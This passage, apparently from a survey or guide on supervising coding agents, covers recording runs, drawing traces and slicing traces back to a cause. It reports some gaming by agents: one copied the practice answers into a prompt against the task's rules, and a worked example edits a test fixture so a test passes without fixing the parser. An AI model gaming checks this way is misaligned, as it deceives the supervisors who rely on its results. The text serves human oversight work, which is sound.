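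*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records such events from inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and also reads the traffic between the agent and the model. It links a model's reply to later events by checking which process started which, how soon the event followed, and whether both contain the same file name or command. It slowed three ordinary tasks by 2.9% on average. The volume of events is a bigger drawback. A team of six sub-agents produced 3,153 events even after AgentSight had merged related ones, so a supervisor would search such a record rather than read it through.

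File snapshots taken by a separate program are probably the best first addition for most everyday work, since they add little overhead and show the work the supervisor has to accept. Kernel events are more useful when an agent can delete data, use passwords or reach production systems.

### Storage

Recording adds little time and storage if the recorder avoids saving the same text repeatedly. A run whose final history is 100,000 tokens long takes up about 0.4 megabytes at four characters per token. Saving every prompt in full, including repeated history, could take 20 megabytes. The schema therefore has a pointer in the `prompt` field, so the recorder can store each piece of text once and list which pieces made up each prompt. Chronicle added 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per recorded call, though only in tiny test runs with a simulated model. The ledger that Dai and colleagues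 used needed 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, or 2.78 times the way they actually stored it.

Limits on how much history a tool keeps do more damage. Khan and K S calculated that a viewer limited to 2 mebibytes (about two million characters) per session would miss 48% of the text in their sessions. Their ledger takes a fifth of the original space because it leaves out prompts, commands and output. It can show that a test ran after the last edit, but not what the test printed.

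### Secrets

A full record also includes passwords and access keys. Khan and K S found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of their 45 sessions. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) reports a far lower rate, 0.46% of 230,935 sessions, but counts only credentials that people pasted into their prompts. Many enter the record in other ways. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes an agent that listed the running processes while debugging. One of the listed commands contained an access key, which the harness added to the conversation.

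The recorder should remove secrets before it writes anything to disk, as Chronicle does, because copies are hard to track down later. The usual method is to search for known patterns, but this misses many secrets. *NovaFabric* (2026) scans its records a second time after redaction, but lists passwords, database connection strings and several kinds of key among the secrets its rules miss. SlotGuard replaces a secret with an invented value in the same format. If the same key always gets the same substitute, a supervisor can still see that two steps used the same account.

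### Tampering and omission

Many recorders protect their logs with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits step 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in step 41. Someone who controls the whole log can recompute all the later hashes to hide an edit, so *aiAuthZ* (2026) recommends storing the latest hash somewhere that person cannot change. Its chain covers hashes of the sensitive contents rather than the contents themselves, so an operator can later erase the contents without breaking the chain.

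A hash chain cannot detect that an event was never logged. Dai and colleagues made a harness leave out a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs, while the outside ledger exposed all 28 falsehoods. Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the underlying argument in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. If an agent sends four emails but logs only three, its log is identical to that of an agent that sent only three, so examining the log cannot establish that it is complete. A mail server's list of sent messages can reveal the fourth email.

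Yue Zhao and colleagues also note that the European Union's AI Act requires automatic event logs for high-risk systems, from December 2027 for some uses, but doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. Whether the rule covers a coding agent depends on how the agent is used. For an ordinary supervisor, the harness probably drops something by accident more often than a person falsifies the log, and a hash chain helps only with falsification.

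### Formats and missing history

Harnesses save their records in different formats, which can change with any update. The nearest thing to a common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing software. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation with a link to the operation that started it, so a sub-agent's work can be recorded under the step that called it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent or workflow, and executing a tool. None of these is specifically for a file change, so a recorder for coding agents has to attach its snapshots separately. The conventions are still marked "Development". Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. A tool that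 reads old traces therefore has to identify which version of the conventions they follow.

Even a complete copy of a harness's files may lack the model's reasoning. Potato's *Coding Agent Trace Annotation*, the manual for a program that people use to label traces, reports that 40 Claude Code sessions contained 6,393 thinking blocks, all of them empty. Anyone who wants that text has to capture it while the agent is running. It would still be the model's own account, so its absence matters less for finding out what happened than for guessing why. When Potato converts a session, it also leaves out the contents of any attempts the user abandoned by rewinding the agent, and records only how many there were.

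When a harness compresses a long history, the model continues from the shorter version. The recorder should keep the original and save the compression as a separate event, as VibeTrace does, along with the text that replaced the history. Otherwise a supervisor may assume that the model still had information it had lost. If the shop agent's harness had compressed the history after the first search, line 31 of `customers.py` could have dropped out of the prompt before the agent edited anything. The log would still contain the line, and only the saved prompt would show that it was missing from the model's input.

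## Getting an overview of a long run

Nobody can read everything a recorder saves, so a supervisor needs an overview of the whole run, small enough to take in at once, to decide which steps to open. People who debug ordinary programs had this problem first, and on a larger scale. In *A Controlled Experiment for Program Comprehension through Trace Visualization*, Cornelissen, Zaidman and van Deursen mention an experiment in which two seconds of running C or C++ code produced a gigabyte of trace data. They also list 21 ways of drawing such traces, published between 1988 and 2008, and note that the inventors of these methods had evaluated them almost entirely through case studies.

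### Ways to shorten a trace

Suppose the shop agent had needed three attempts to fix the pricing code, with the tests failing twice before they passed. An overview could draw its eight steps in any of these forms:

```
Timeline         search  read  edit  test  edit  test  edit  test
Repeats merged   search  read  (edit  test) x 3
Action graph     search -> read -> edit <-> test
Phases           locating: 2 steps    repairing: 6 steps
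```

A timeline shows one mark per step, in order, usually coloured by type of action. It hides the content of the steps, so an edit to the wrong file looks like any other edit. Merging repeated steps saves space but also hides the difference between two failing test runs and a passing one.

An action graph shows each distinct action once, with a line for every move from one action to the next. Loops are easy to see, but a reader can't tell whether the agent finished with an edit or a test. A list of phases is the shortest overview but needs the most interpretation. For example, running tests before the first edit helps locate a bug, while running the same tests afterwards checks a fix, so a rule based only on the command will misclassify one of them.

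All four forms are safer if each mark links back to the full step. *Tracers for debugging and program exploration* (Chiplunkar and Pit-Claudel, 2026) describes a tool that does this for program traces, showing the trace beside the source code. Selecting a line of code highlights every moment in the trace when that line ran, and selecting a moment in the trace highlights the corresponding code. In the shop, selecting line 31 of `customers.py` would lead to the point where a discount of 0 became `None`.

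### Extravis: a timeline and a circle

*Execution trace analysis through massive sequence and circular bundle views* (Cornelissen, Zaidman and colleagues, 2008) introduced Extravis, a viewer that shows one program trace in two linked views. The massive sequence view is a timeline with the program's classes, the units that make up Java code, listed across the top and grouped into packages. Below them, each call is a thin horizontal line between the class that made it and the class that received it, with the earliest calls at the top.

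The circular bundle view is a call graph that places the same classes around a circle and draws curves across the middle between classes that call each other, with thicker curves for more calls. Curves that connect the same packages are bundled together, which keeps a crowded picture readable. Closing a package replaces its classes with a single segment. Selecting part of the timeline limits the circle to calls from that part, and selecting a class in the circle greys out every call in the timeline that doesn't involve it.

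Cornelissen and colleagues tried Extravis on Checkstyle, a program that checks Java code against style rules. They wrote down the stages they expected, then looked for them in the trace. The timeline showed five blocks. Four matched the expected stages, and the fifth was a few checks that work on a file's raw text and so don't need Checkstyle's usual analysis of the file's structure. Within one block they noticed 16 vertical stripes, which came from the classes that check documentation comments, and the input file had 16 documented methods. Finding this took them a few hours.

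A long trace has more calls than the screen has rows of pixels, so several calls must share a row. Extravis gives rare calls extra weight when it mixes the colours in a row, to keep a single unusual call visible among thousands of routine ones. The circle can show the order of calls only by colour, which Cornelissen and colleagues found harder to read than a list. They also removed events such as mouse movements and logging from two of their three traces before drawing them, and they warn that such filtering can discard something a reader needs.

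### Which questions Extravis helped with

In the controlled experiment, Cornelissen and colleagues gave 34 people 90 minutes to answer eight questions about Checkstyle. Most were doctoral or master's students, and six worked in industry. Half used only Eclipse, a standard programming environment. The other half also had Extravis, loaded with two traces of 31,260 and 17,126 calls. Each answer could earn up to four points.

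| Question | Eclipse | Eclipse and Extravis |
|---|---|---|
| What are the main stages of a run? | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Which three classes receive many calls but make few? | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Which class belongs in a different package? | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| What happens to one check from creation to end? | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Which calls pass between two given classes? | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| How do the calls differ for another check? | 1.5 | 3.1 |
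| How does a warning reach the user? | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Does a given check report a warning on this file? | 2.6 | 3.2 |

On the first six questions, the Extravis group took 22% less time (59.9 minutes against 77.0) and scored 43% higher (17.9 points out of 24 against 12.5). Cornelissen and colleagues left the last two questions out of these totals because three people had not finished them.

The largest gains came on the two questions about specific calls. A Java class can inherit methods through a chain of parent classes, so a person reading the code has to search the whole chain, while the trace lists the calls that took place. There was little gain on the question about the main stages, which is closest to asking what happened in a run.

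People using only Eclipse were faster and scored higher than Extravis users on the question about how a warning reaches the user. The question named no class to start from, and Cornelissen and colleagues think the Extravis users didn't know what to look for. The Eclipse-only users picked one check and followed its warning through the code. A supervisor who opens an agent's run with only a vague worry may have the same trouble, and would probably do better to start from one wrong output.

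The Eclipse group had neither a trace nor a viewer, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the viewer's drawing of the trace and how much from having a trace. Cornelissen and colleagues argue that nobody could have used traces of that size without a tool. That is probably true of raw text, but a plain search box might have worked as well as the viewer.

### A circle against a city

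In *Comparing Trace Visualizations for Program Comprehension through Controlled Experiments*, Fittkau, Finke and colleagues gave two groups the same program traces but different viewers. Neither group could see the source code. One group used Extravis, and the other used the researchers' own tool, ExplorViz, which draws a program as a city. Packages are flat slabs, classes are blocks standing on them, and lines between the blocks are calls. A taller block means the program created more objects of that class. ExplorViz starts with most packages closed and lets the user open them, whereas Extravis starts with everything open.

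| | PMD: 279 classes, 421,239 calls | Babsi: 42 classes, 388 calls |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 24 | 47 |
| Minutes, Extravis and ExplorViz | 47.7 and 34.3 | 31.6 and 29.1 |
| Points, Extravis and ExplorViz | 8.4 and 13.6 | 9.4 and 13.0 |

ExplorViz users gave more correct answers about both programs, by 61% for the large one and 39% for the small one, Babsi. They saved time only on the large program, as the two-minute difference on Babsi could easily be due to chance. All participants were students, mostly at the university that develops ExplorViz, though Fittkau and colleagues didn't tell them who had made which tool.

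The screen recordings explain many of the errors. Some Extravis users forgot whether red meant incoming or outgoing calls and searched for the wrong colour. Others missed a call because it was one thin line in a large trace. Users worked through the timeline piece by piece, but Extravis didn't mark the pieces they had viewed, so some skipped one without noticing. Two never pressed the button that shows the full trace and answered from 0.02% of it. ExplorViz users had trouble with overlapping lines and names. *Semantic Zoom and Mini-Maps for Software Cities* (2025) adds to ExplorViz a zoom that changes the level of detail and a small map for orientation.

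These are mostly faults of particular designs, and a maker of agent viewers can avoid them with a permanent legend, marks on visited steps, and a clear notice whenever the screen shows only part of a run.

### VibeTrace and AgentGUI

An agent trace has far fewer events than a program trace, but each event contains much more text. In *Graphectory Viewer*, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) measured 3,973 runs by two coding agents. The average log had 35,664 lines, while the average action graph had about 35 nodes. Merging repeated actions reduced the graphs by only 15% on average, so nearly all of the compression came from hiding text behind the nodes. An agent overview therefore has room to show every step, and the main risk is that the reader never opens an important one.

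VibeTrace, the viewer that Yan and colleagues built for the open-source coding agent OpenCode, divides each task into cards, one for each subtask or sub-agent. A card contains a graph that runs from the request to the outcome, with an icon for each action. Larger icons took longer, the opacity of an icon indicates how many tokens the action used, and red marks a failed action. Below the graph are the card's total time, cost and number of model calls. Hovering over an icon shows the command and its output, and clicking it opens the matching part of the conversation. (A user can also restart the agent from an earlier icon, which a later section covers.)

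Yan and colleagues tested VibeTrace's drawings with 20 people who had used coding agents. They took ten fragments of real sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question about each, on what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. Everyone answered five questions using the drawings and five using OpenCode's ordinary display. They got 95% right with the drawings and took 44.0 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 99.7 seconds with the ordinary display. But the researchers had already chosen the fragment that contained each answer, and finding that fragment is much of the work in a ten-hour run.

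AgentGUI, by Zhao and colleagues, shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Opening a desk shows a feed of the agent's activity, a timeline of how long each part took, the terminal output, a technical log and the files. Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI and about another in the standard dashboard for the same agent. The runs had already finished, lasted 19 to 40 minutes, and involved training an image classifier or improving a prompt. Participants averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. Their accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, although one score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of that gap.

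Eight people are enough to detect a large and consistent difference. If the viewer made no difference, each person's gap in time could just as easily have gone the other way, which gives 2⁸ = 256 equally likely combinations. Only six of them produce an average gap as large as the real one, which gives the reported p-value of 0.023. For questions about where the time went, the p-value was 0.008, or two in 256. This is the lowest value the test can give, and it occurs only if all eight people were faster with AgentGUI.

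The quiz also included instructions on where to look in each viewer. This was fair to both viewers, but it meant the study measured how quickly people look up answers to questions they are given, whereas a supervisor has to think of the question first.

Results are weaker when researchers test understanding more broadly. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) had 16 developers make three successive changes to a project with a coding agent. Half had only a chat window. The others also had a graph, drawn by a language model, that showed the project's main parts and highlighted those the agent had just changed. Both groups then scored about the same on the main test of how well they understood the project. The graph users showed a better grasp of how the parts related, but reported higher mental demand and less trust in the agent. Lower trust may be a good thing if the graph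 gave them reasons for doubt, but the comparison can't show whether it did. AgentStepper had also made little difference to comprehension. So far, there is much better evidence that pictures of agent work help people find a known kind of fact than that they help people understand the work.

### Other designs for agent traces

Graphectory Viewer draws an action graph and colours each action by phase: locating the problem, changing the code, or checking the change. The phase depends partly on context, so `pytest` counts as locating before an edit and checking after one. If an agent issues the same command in both phases, the viewer draws one node with two colours. A list beside the graph shows which files the agent viewed and edited, and when. A separate diagram combines many runs into bands that flow from phase to phase, showing, for instance, how many failed runs never reached a check.

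Jyu and colleagues asked five people to search sets of 25 runs for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times or an output longer than 20,000 characters. The participants found 21 of 25 with Graphectory Viewer and 2 of 25 with a command-line viewer. Everyone used the command-line viewer first, and Jyu and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may favour visual search. A short script could also do most of these searches.

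*A Time-Based Visualization for Agent-Based Codebase Interactions*, by Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, describes Agent ATO, a tool that shows every step of a run in order on a timeline. Four more rows repeat the timeline to highlight searching for files, reading, writing, and running programs. A graph underneath separates the tokens the model wrote from those that tools returned. Kawamoto and colleagues ran one agent ten times on the same bug in a photo application. Two of the runs made similar repairs, but one alternated edits with tests, while the other ran no tests after its edits. This difference takes seconds to see on the timeline and would not appear in the final code. The researchers have not yet tested Agent ATO with users.

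*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) goes into more detail than the other tools. It splits each step into a thought, an action and a result, with labelled connections between them. One label means that a test result informed the agent's next thought, and another means that the agent misinterpreted the result. These labels come closer to explaining a failure than colours that mark steps as "edit" or "test", but a person has to assign them. Bouzenia and Pradel needed months to label 14,000 such pairs, so this approach suits a researcher with a few important runs better than a supervisor who has to check twenty in a morning. Five researchers tried TraceView and rated it highly overall, but one gave it the lowest possible score for whether they could read the graph without guessing.

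*SEAVIEW* (Bula, Pujar and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for people who run an agent on a whole benchmark. The tool separates tasks that failed because of a broken machine or a lost connection from those where the agent made a mistake, and compares results before and after a change to the agent. A user study asked ten researchers and developers how they already did this work. Separating the failures took them about 15 minutes per experiment, and comparing results took 10 to 30. The study didn't measure how long the work takes with SeaView.

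These viewers all organize a run around actions, whereas *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tool for research agents, organizes it around decisions. It draws a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with the reason for each decision and the files each direction produced. In one example, an agent narrows six families of models to two overnight, a choice that affects every later result but is a single moment in the log. The 14 researchers who tried Atlas reported that decisions were clearer and the workload lower than with a chat window and a list of files. *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws a live graph of a research agent's steps, and the evidence for it also consists of users' opinions. A tree of decisions could help people supervising coding agents answer "why" questions.

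### Choosing a view

Most of the studies of agent viewers compared one new viewer with a log or a plain interface, so they don't show which kind of picture is best for a given question. The suggestions below are based on what each kind shows and hides.

| Question | View to start with | What to open next |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent test its work after the last edit? | Timeline coloured by type of action | The test command and its output |
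| Is the agent going in circles? | Action graph with repeats merged | The first and last repeat, to see whether anything changed |
| What did the agent look at before it edited? | Timeline with a list of files | The part of each file it read |
| Where did the time or money go? | Timeline with duration and tokens | The few largest steps |
| What else could this change affect? | Graph of the project's parts | The code behind each connection, if a model drew the graph |
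| What did the agent decide against? | Tree of decisions | The steps where it decided |
| Which parts of the delivered program call each other? | Circle or city drawn from a program trace | The individual calls |

A plain timeline is probably the best default for everyday supervision. It shows events in order, and a program can draw it from the log without using a model to interpret anything.

### When the picture misleads

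In VibeTrace, as in many viewers, red means that an action returned an error. Yan and colleagues describe a user who asked an agent to compare two ways of building an interface and present the results as a web page. The trace had three red icons. The first appeared when a search service refused a request because it had received too many, but later searches worked. The other two were serious. The agent did the research but could not save the page because it did not have permission to write files. All three icons were the same shade of red, so the user had to open them to tell the difference.

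The opposite mistake, trusting a bad run that shows no errors, is more dangerous because nothing prompts the reader to look. In one run in the AgentGUI study, training failed three times before the agent produced a classifier that passed. In another, the agent had to improve a prompt for answering medical questions. Its final prompt got every practice question right because the agent had copied the answers into it, which the task forbade. The prompt scored 42% on new questions. A viewer that marks errors would draw attention to the first run, which was honest, and could mark nothing in the second.

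The original shop run would look even better on the timeline, although the code would still give customers with a zero discount 10% off. Under Agent ATO's rules, `grep` counts as reading, `sed -i` as both reading and writing, and `pytest` as running a program. The timeline would therefore show the agent reading the code, changing it and testing the change, which is the pattern a supervisor hopes to see.

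Several other signs should make a supervisor suspicious of a tidy picture:

- The colours come from the names of commands, so a script that deletes files may be marked only as running a program. Kawamoto and colleagues' rules catch some cases of this and miss others.
- A mark for an edit rests only on the tool's success message, which was false in the RepairAgent case.
- The viewer hides "unimportant" commands by default, or opens on part of the run without displaying how much it has left out.
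- The last mark says "completed" because the agent stopped, not because anyone checked the result.

A supervisor can quickly test any overview by opening a few steps that it does not highlight. The last edit and the test run after it are good places to start, because the supervisor can compare them directly with the original request. In the shop example, the supervisor would open the `pytest` step, see that it ran only `tests/test_pricing.py`, and ask which tests cover the code that loads a customer.

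## Tracing a bad result back to its cause

An overview can show a supervisor that something in a run went wrong. To find out why, the supervisor usually has to work backwards from one bad result, such as the shop's $72 charge for an $80 order. Slicing automates part of this work for ordinary programs, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to agent traces.

### How a slice works

Here is the shop's code after the agent's fix. The pricing rule spans several lines instead of one to make the links easier to see, and line 32 is new.

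```
customers.py  31   discount = row['discount'] or None
              32   name = row['name'].strip()

pricing.py    12   if discount is None:
              13       rate = 0.10
              14   else:
              15       rate = discount
              16   return price * (1 - rate)
```

Two kinds of dependence connect these lines. A statement has a data dependence on an earlier one if it uses a variable that the earlier one set, and the program can get from the earlier statement to the later one without setting that variable again. Line 16 has a data dependence on lines 13 and 15. Control dependence concerns whether a statement runs. *Sliced Slices* (Kumar, Sanyal and Khedker, 2014) defines a statement as control dependent on one branch of a condition if the program is bound to reach the statement after taking that branch, but could have avoided it by taking another. Line 13 has a control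 dependence on line 12.

A dependence graph has a node for each statement and a link from each statement to those it depends on. To slice a program, a tool starts from a chosen point, called the slicing criterion, and collects everything it can reach along the links:

```
slice = {criterion}
to_do = [criterion]
while to_do:
    node = to_do.pop()
    for cause in depends_on[node]:
        if cause not in slice:
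            slice.add(cause)
            to_do.append(cause)
```

If a → b means that a depends on b, the backward slice of c is the set {s : c →* s}, where →* means zero or more links. The loop visits each link at most once, so it is fast even on a large graph, but building the graph is harder.

A static slice covers every way the program could run. Starting from line 16, it includes lines 12, 13, 15 and 31 and whatever set the price, but not line 32. A dynamic slice covers one recorded execution. For the customer who paid 72 dollars, line 15 never ran, so the slice leads from line 16 to lines 13, 12 and 31. The search has to follow control dependences to get past line 13, because the constant 0.10 has no data dependences.

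Static slices are often too long to read. They average 25% to 30% of a program, or 25,000 to 30,000 lines of a 100,000-line program. Kumar and colleagues shorten them by leaving out conditions that only determine whether the program reaches the chosen point. For example, if the program calculates a wrong price, an earlier check that the basket isn't empty can't be the cause. In more than half of their cases, the shorter slice was under 10% of the program.

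Slices also can't include missing code. The fault in Vessey's sales report was a missing statement, so a slice could at best have led the programmers to the neighbouring code.

### Twelve steps and two edits

An agent trace can have slices too, with files taking the place of variables. Suppose the shop imports price lists from suppliers, who write one thousand two hundred and fifty euros as `1.250,00`. The parser, the code that reads these lists, turns this into 1.25, and a test fails. The test takes its input from `prices.csv`, a fixture, which means data prepared for a test. The agent then does the following:

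| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the project's files | |
| 2 | Run `test_import` | Fails: expected 1250.0, got 1.25 |
| 3 | Read `test_import.py` | |
| 4 | Read `parser.py` | |
| 5 | Search for other code that calls the parser | |
| 6 | Read `prices.csv` | |
| 7 | Edit `parser.py` | New rule for reading numbers |
| 8 | Edit `prices.csv` | `1.250,00` becomes `1250,00` |
| 9 | Edit `CHANGELOG.md` | |
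| 10 | Run the style checker | No complaints |
| 11 | List the changed files | |
| 12 | Run `test_import` | Passes |

If the recorder logs which files each command opened, a program can find the links without a model's help. Step 12 used three of the project's files: the test file, which hadn't changed; the parser, last written in step 7; and the fixture, last written in step 8. The slice therefore contains steps 7, 8 and 12 and leaves out the other nine.

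This saves the supervisor a good deal of reading and brings the fixture edit to the surface. But the supervisor still needs to know whether the agent repaired the parser or only changed the data until the fault stopped showing. The old parser used `float(text.split(',')[0])`, which keeps the part before the comma. Step 7 could have replaced it with either of these:

```
A   float(text.replace('.', '').replace(',', '.'))
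B   float(text.replace(',', '.'))
```

Version A reads `1.250,00` correctly, but version B turns it into `1.250.00`, which isn't a number, so the import crashes on a real price list. With B, the test passes only because the fixture no longer contains such a price. The slice is the same for both versions because the test read the same two edited files.

Even with version A, the test would have passed with either edit alone, because the old parser could already read `1250,00`. A dependence only means that an edit could have affected the result. To learn whether it did, someone has to rerun the test with that edit undone, as the next section describes.

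The three-step slice also doesn't show why the agent edited the fixture. Steps 2, 3, 4 and 6 probably influenced that edit, and adding them makes the slice seven steps long. But the harness sent the model the whole history each time, so every earlier step could have affected every later choice. A slice that included every possible influence would contain all twelve steps.

### Do slices help people?

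In 1982 Weiser tested whether programmers already slice programs in their heads. *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) describes the experiment. Twenty-one programmers worked on three unfamiliar programs of 75 to 150 lines, then tried to say which fragments of the code they had seen. They recognized slices significantly more often than random fragments. This suggests that people follow dependences while debugging, but it doesn't show that they would do better if a tool gave them the slice.

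The first experiments with tools, which Parnin and Orso also summarize, had mixed results:

- Weiser and Lyle found no benefit from a slicing tool on a program of about 100 lines. They then tried a 25-line program, a paper printout and a narrower kind of slice that also used passing tests. People with the printout found some of the bugs faster.
- Kusumoto and colleagues gave a slicing tool to three of six students. It made no significant difference on programs of around 400 lines. On programs of 25 to 52 lines, the two groups' times differed significantly for some programs but not for others.
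- Francel and Rugaber watched 17 students debug a 200-line program without such a tool. Only four sliced it of their own accord. Those four understood the program better and the others worked less systematically, but better programmers may simply be more likely to slice.

The tools helped only on programs short enough to read in full, but groups of three people are too small to rule out a benefit on longer ones. Parnin and Orso counted fewer than 100 participants across all the studies of debugging tools they knew of.

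Bañados Schwerter, Garcia and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study of TypeSlicer, a mock-up of a tool that blurs all the code outside a dynamic slice. Thirty programmers each worked on six short TypeScript programs that stopped with an error, three with slices and three without. They marked the parts they would change and described a repair, but could not edit or rerun anything. The researchers had prepared the slices in advance.

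The slices clearly changed what people proposed. In one program, a function that worked on text received another function that returned numbers. Without slices, 80% of participants suggested changing the function that received the wrong kind of value, while with slices, 57% suggested changing the one that supplied it. In another program, a list of strings contained a number. With slices, the share who marked the line where the program crashed fell from 36% to 6%, and 78% wanted to change the list instead. But the mistake the researchers had built into that program was a loop that ran once too often, so the slices moved attention away from the crash without clearly moving it to the mistake. Some of the programs had several reasonable repairs, and the main results cover where people looked and what they suggested, so they can't show that slices made anyone more accurate.

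In 30% of the tasks where participants had slices, they never looked at the full program. If a slice of an agent run left out an important step, some supervisors would probably never notice.

### Asking why about something on the screen

A conventional slicing tool makes the user choose a line of code to start from, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the program. The Whyline lets the user start from the program's output. *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2009) describes a version that works on recordings of Java programs. The user reproduces the problem, quits the program and opens the recording, then moves a slider to the moment when the problem was visible. Clicking on a line, word or error message brings up a menu of questions about it.

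One example of the Whyline's use is a painting program that draws strokes in the wrong colour. The user clicks on a stroke and asks why it has that colour. The Whyline shows the events that led to it on a timeline beside the source code. For each event, the user can ask a further question about each thing it depended on. Asking where the colour came from leads to a line that uses the green slider's value for the blue part of the colour. In an earlier study, people using ordinary methods took a median of 10 minutes to find this bug.

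The Whyline's answers are slices that the user opens one link at a time. By default, it skips calls that only pass a value along and hides the inner workings of code that the developer neither wrote nor referred to. In the shop example, a user could click the 72.00 and ask why the rate was 0.10, then why the discount was missing, and the second answer would be line 31.

"Why didn't" questions are about something that did not appear. The tool searches for code that would have produced it, then shows which condition kept that code from running or which call never happened. These searches could take up to a minute, and participants in the experiment rarely asked such questions.

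That experiment used two real bug reports from ArgoUML, a design program with 150,000 lines of code. Twenty master's students, most with some industry experience, had 30 minutes per report to find the cause and recommend a change. Ten used the Whyline, and the other ten used a conventional debugger, which pauses a program at chosen lines, in an otherwise identical interface. Neither group could edit the code.

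| | Whyline | Conventional debugger |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a checkbox that does nothing | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Find out why a list omits a class | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Median text searches, first and second task | 0.5 and 1 | 7 and 8 |

Ko and Myers conclude that Whyline users succeeded about three times as often and worked about twice as fast. Both figures match the results of the checkbox task. On the harder task, the groups took equally long because most people used all the time allowed. The difference in success on that task is also less certain, because all four successes would fall in the same group about 9% of the time even if the tool had no effect.

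Even so, the checkbox result is among the strongest evidence that a slicing tool can help people in a large, unfamiliar program. People with the ordinary debugger often opened the method that contained the bug, decided it was unimportant and never returned, like the developer who scrolled past "Autosave" in Robillard and colleagues' study. Whyline users recognized the right method sooner. But on the harder task, those who found it still needed considerable time to understand the bug. The tool can explain why a program did something, but it has no information about the intended behavior.

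### Ranked lists of suspicious lines

Another group of tools compares passing and failing tests and ranks lines by how suspicious they are. Tarantula, the method that Parnin and Orso tested, gives each line a score of F / (F + P), where F is the share of failing tests that run the line and P is the share of passing tests that do. A line that runs only in failing tests scores 1.

Suppose the shop has three tests that load a customer, one with a 5% discount, one with a missing discount and one with a zero discount. Only the zero-discount test fails. Line 31 runs in all three tests, so it scores 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Line 13, which sets the rate to 0.10, runs in the failing test and one of the two passing tests, so it scores 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. Line 13 is correct, but it ranks above line 31, which is faulty. The dynamic slice of the failing test contains both lines and does not rank them.

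Parnin and Orso gave graduate students two bugs, one in the game Tetris and one in NanoXML, a program for reading data files. In the main experiment, 24 students each had a ranked list for one bug and ordinary tools for the other. On Tetris, students took an average of 12 minutes 42 seconds with the list and 14 minutes 14 seconds without it. On NanoXML, they took 20 minutes 16 seconds with it and 22 minutes 30 seconds without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten strongest students, the list did save time on Tetris (8 minutes 51 seconds against 14 minutes 28 seconds).

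The logs show that students jumped around the list, looking for lines that fitted their own ideas about the bug, so a good ranking might not be enough. Ten students clicked on the faulty line, but only one stopped there. The others kept using the list for another ten minutes on average. This fits the finding that correct hypotheses helped programmers more than correct locations. The list may have had a benefit besides speed, though. Several students without it made the Tetris symptom disappear but left the fault in place, and none of those who fixed the bug with the list did this.

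Xie and colleagues concluded from a study with 17 debugging tasks that ranked lists could weaken programmers' ability to find faults. In *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful*, Xia, Bao and colleagues object that the programs were toys of 17 to 500 lines and the participants were students. Their own study had 36 professionals work on 16 real bugs in projects of 22,000 to 96,000 lines. The professionals took an average of 11 minutes to find and fix a bug when the faulty line was among the first five on the list, 16 minutes when it was sixth to tenth, and 26 minutes without a list.

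Those lists came from the researchers, who knew the answers and always put the fault in the top ten. In Parnin and Orso's study, the NanoXML fault was originally ranked 83rd. The two studies are compatible if a short, accurate list helps and a long, unreliable one doesn't. In a follow-up with only ten participants, Parnin and Orso moved the NanoXML fault up to 16th place and found no measurable difference, which doesn't quite fit this explanation.

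A viewer that marks suspicious steps in an agent trace should mark very few, and its developers should measure how often those marks are correct.

### Links that pass through a prompt

In the twelve-step run, a program could find the links between the edits and the test from the files alone. But in agent runs, earlier steps mostly influence later ones through the prompt, so a tool has to infer those links, usually by asking another model.

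Three of the four methods below were tested on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. In each run, a person labelled the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The last column gives the share of the 126 shorter runs in which a method identified exactly that step.

| Method | Where the links come from | How it uses them | Exact step |
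|---|---|---|---|
| STRACE | A model reads the agent's source code and lists which parts feed or control others | Slices backwards from the failure, then a model picks the part at fault | Not tested |
| BLADE | A model chooses the earlier steps that each step relies on | A model checks how each step used its sources, then judges the whole run | 54.0% |
| Adaptive influence graphs | An agent builds a graph of inherited errors for each run | A second agent follows the links back and checks them against the log | 55.2% |
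| SIRCA | Shared words, numbers and files, plus a model's judgement | Works back from a complaint and estimates which repair would resolve it | 44.4% |

The methods ran on different models, so small gaps between these scores mean little.

STRACE, described in *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is the closest to ordinary slicing. It starts where the failure became visible, follows data and control links backwards, and discards every step that the links don't reach. STRACE is meant to improve agents automatically, so a model then rewrites the instructions for the part at fault. On a set of formal verification tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 42.5% to 58.5%, which is indirect evidence that the slices contained something useful. However, the links are between parts of the agent rather than individual steps. A typical coding agent is one model in a loop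 with a few tools, so the links would probably connect almost every step to the failure.

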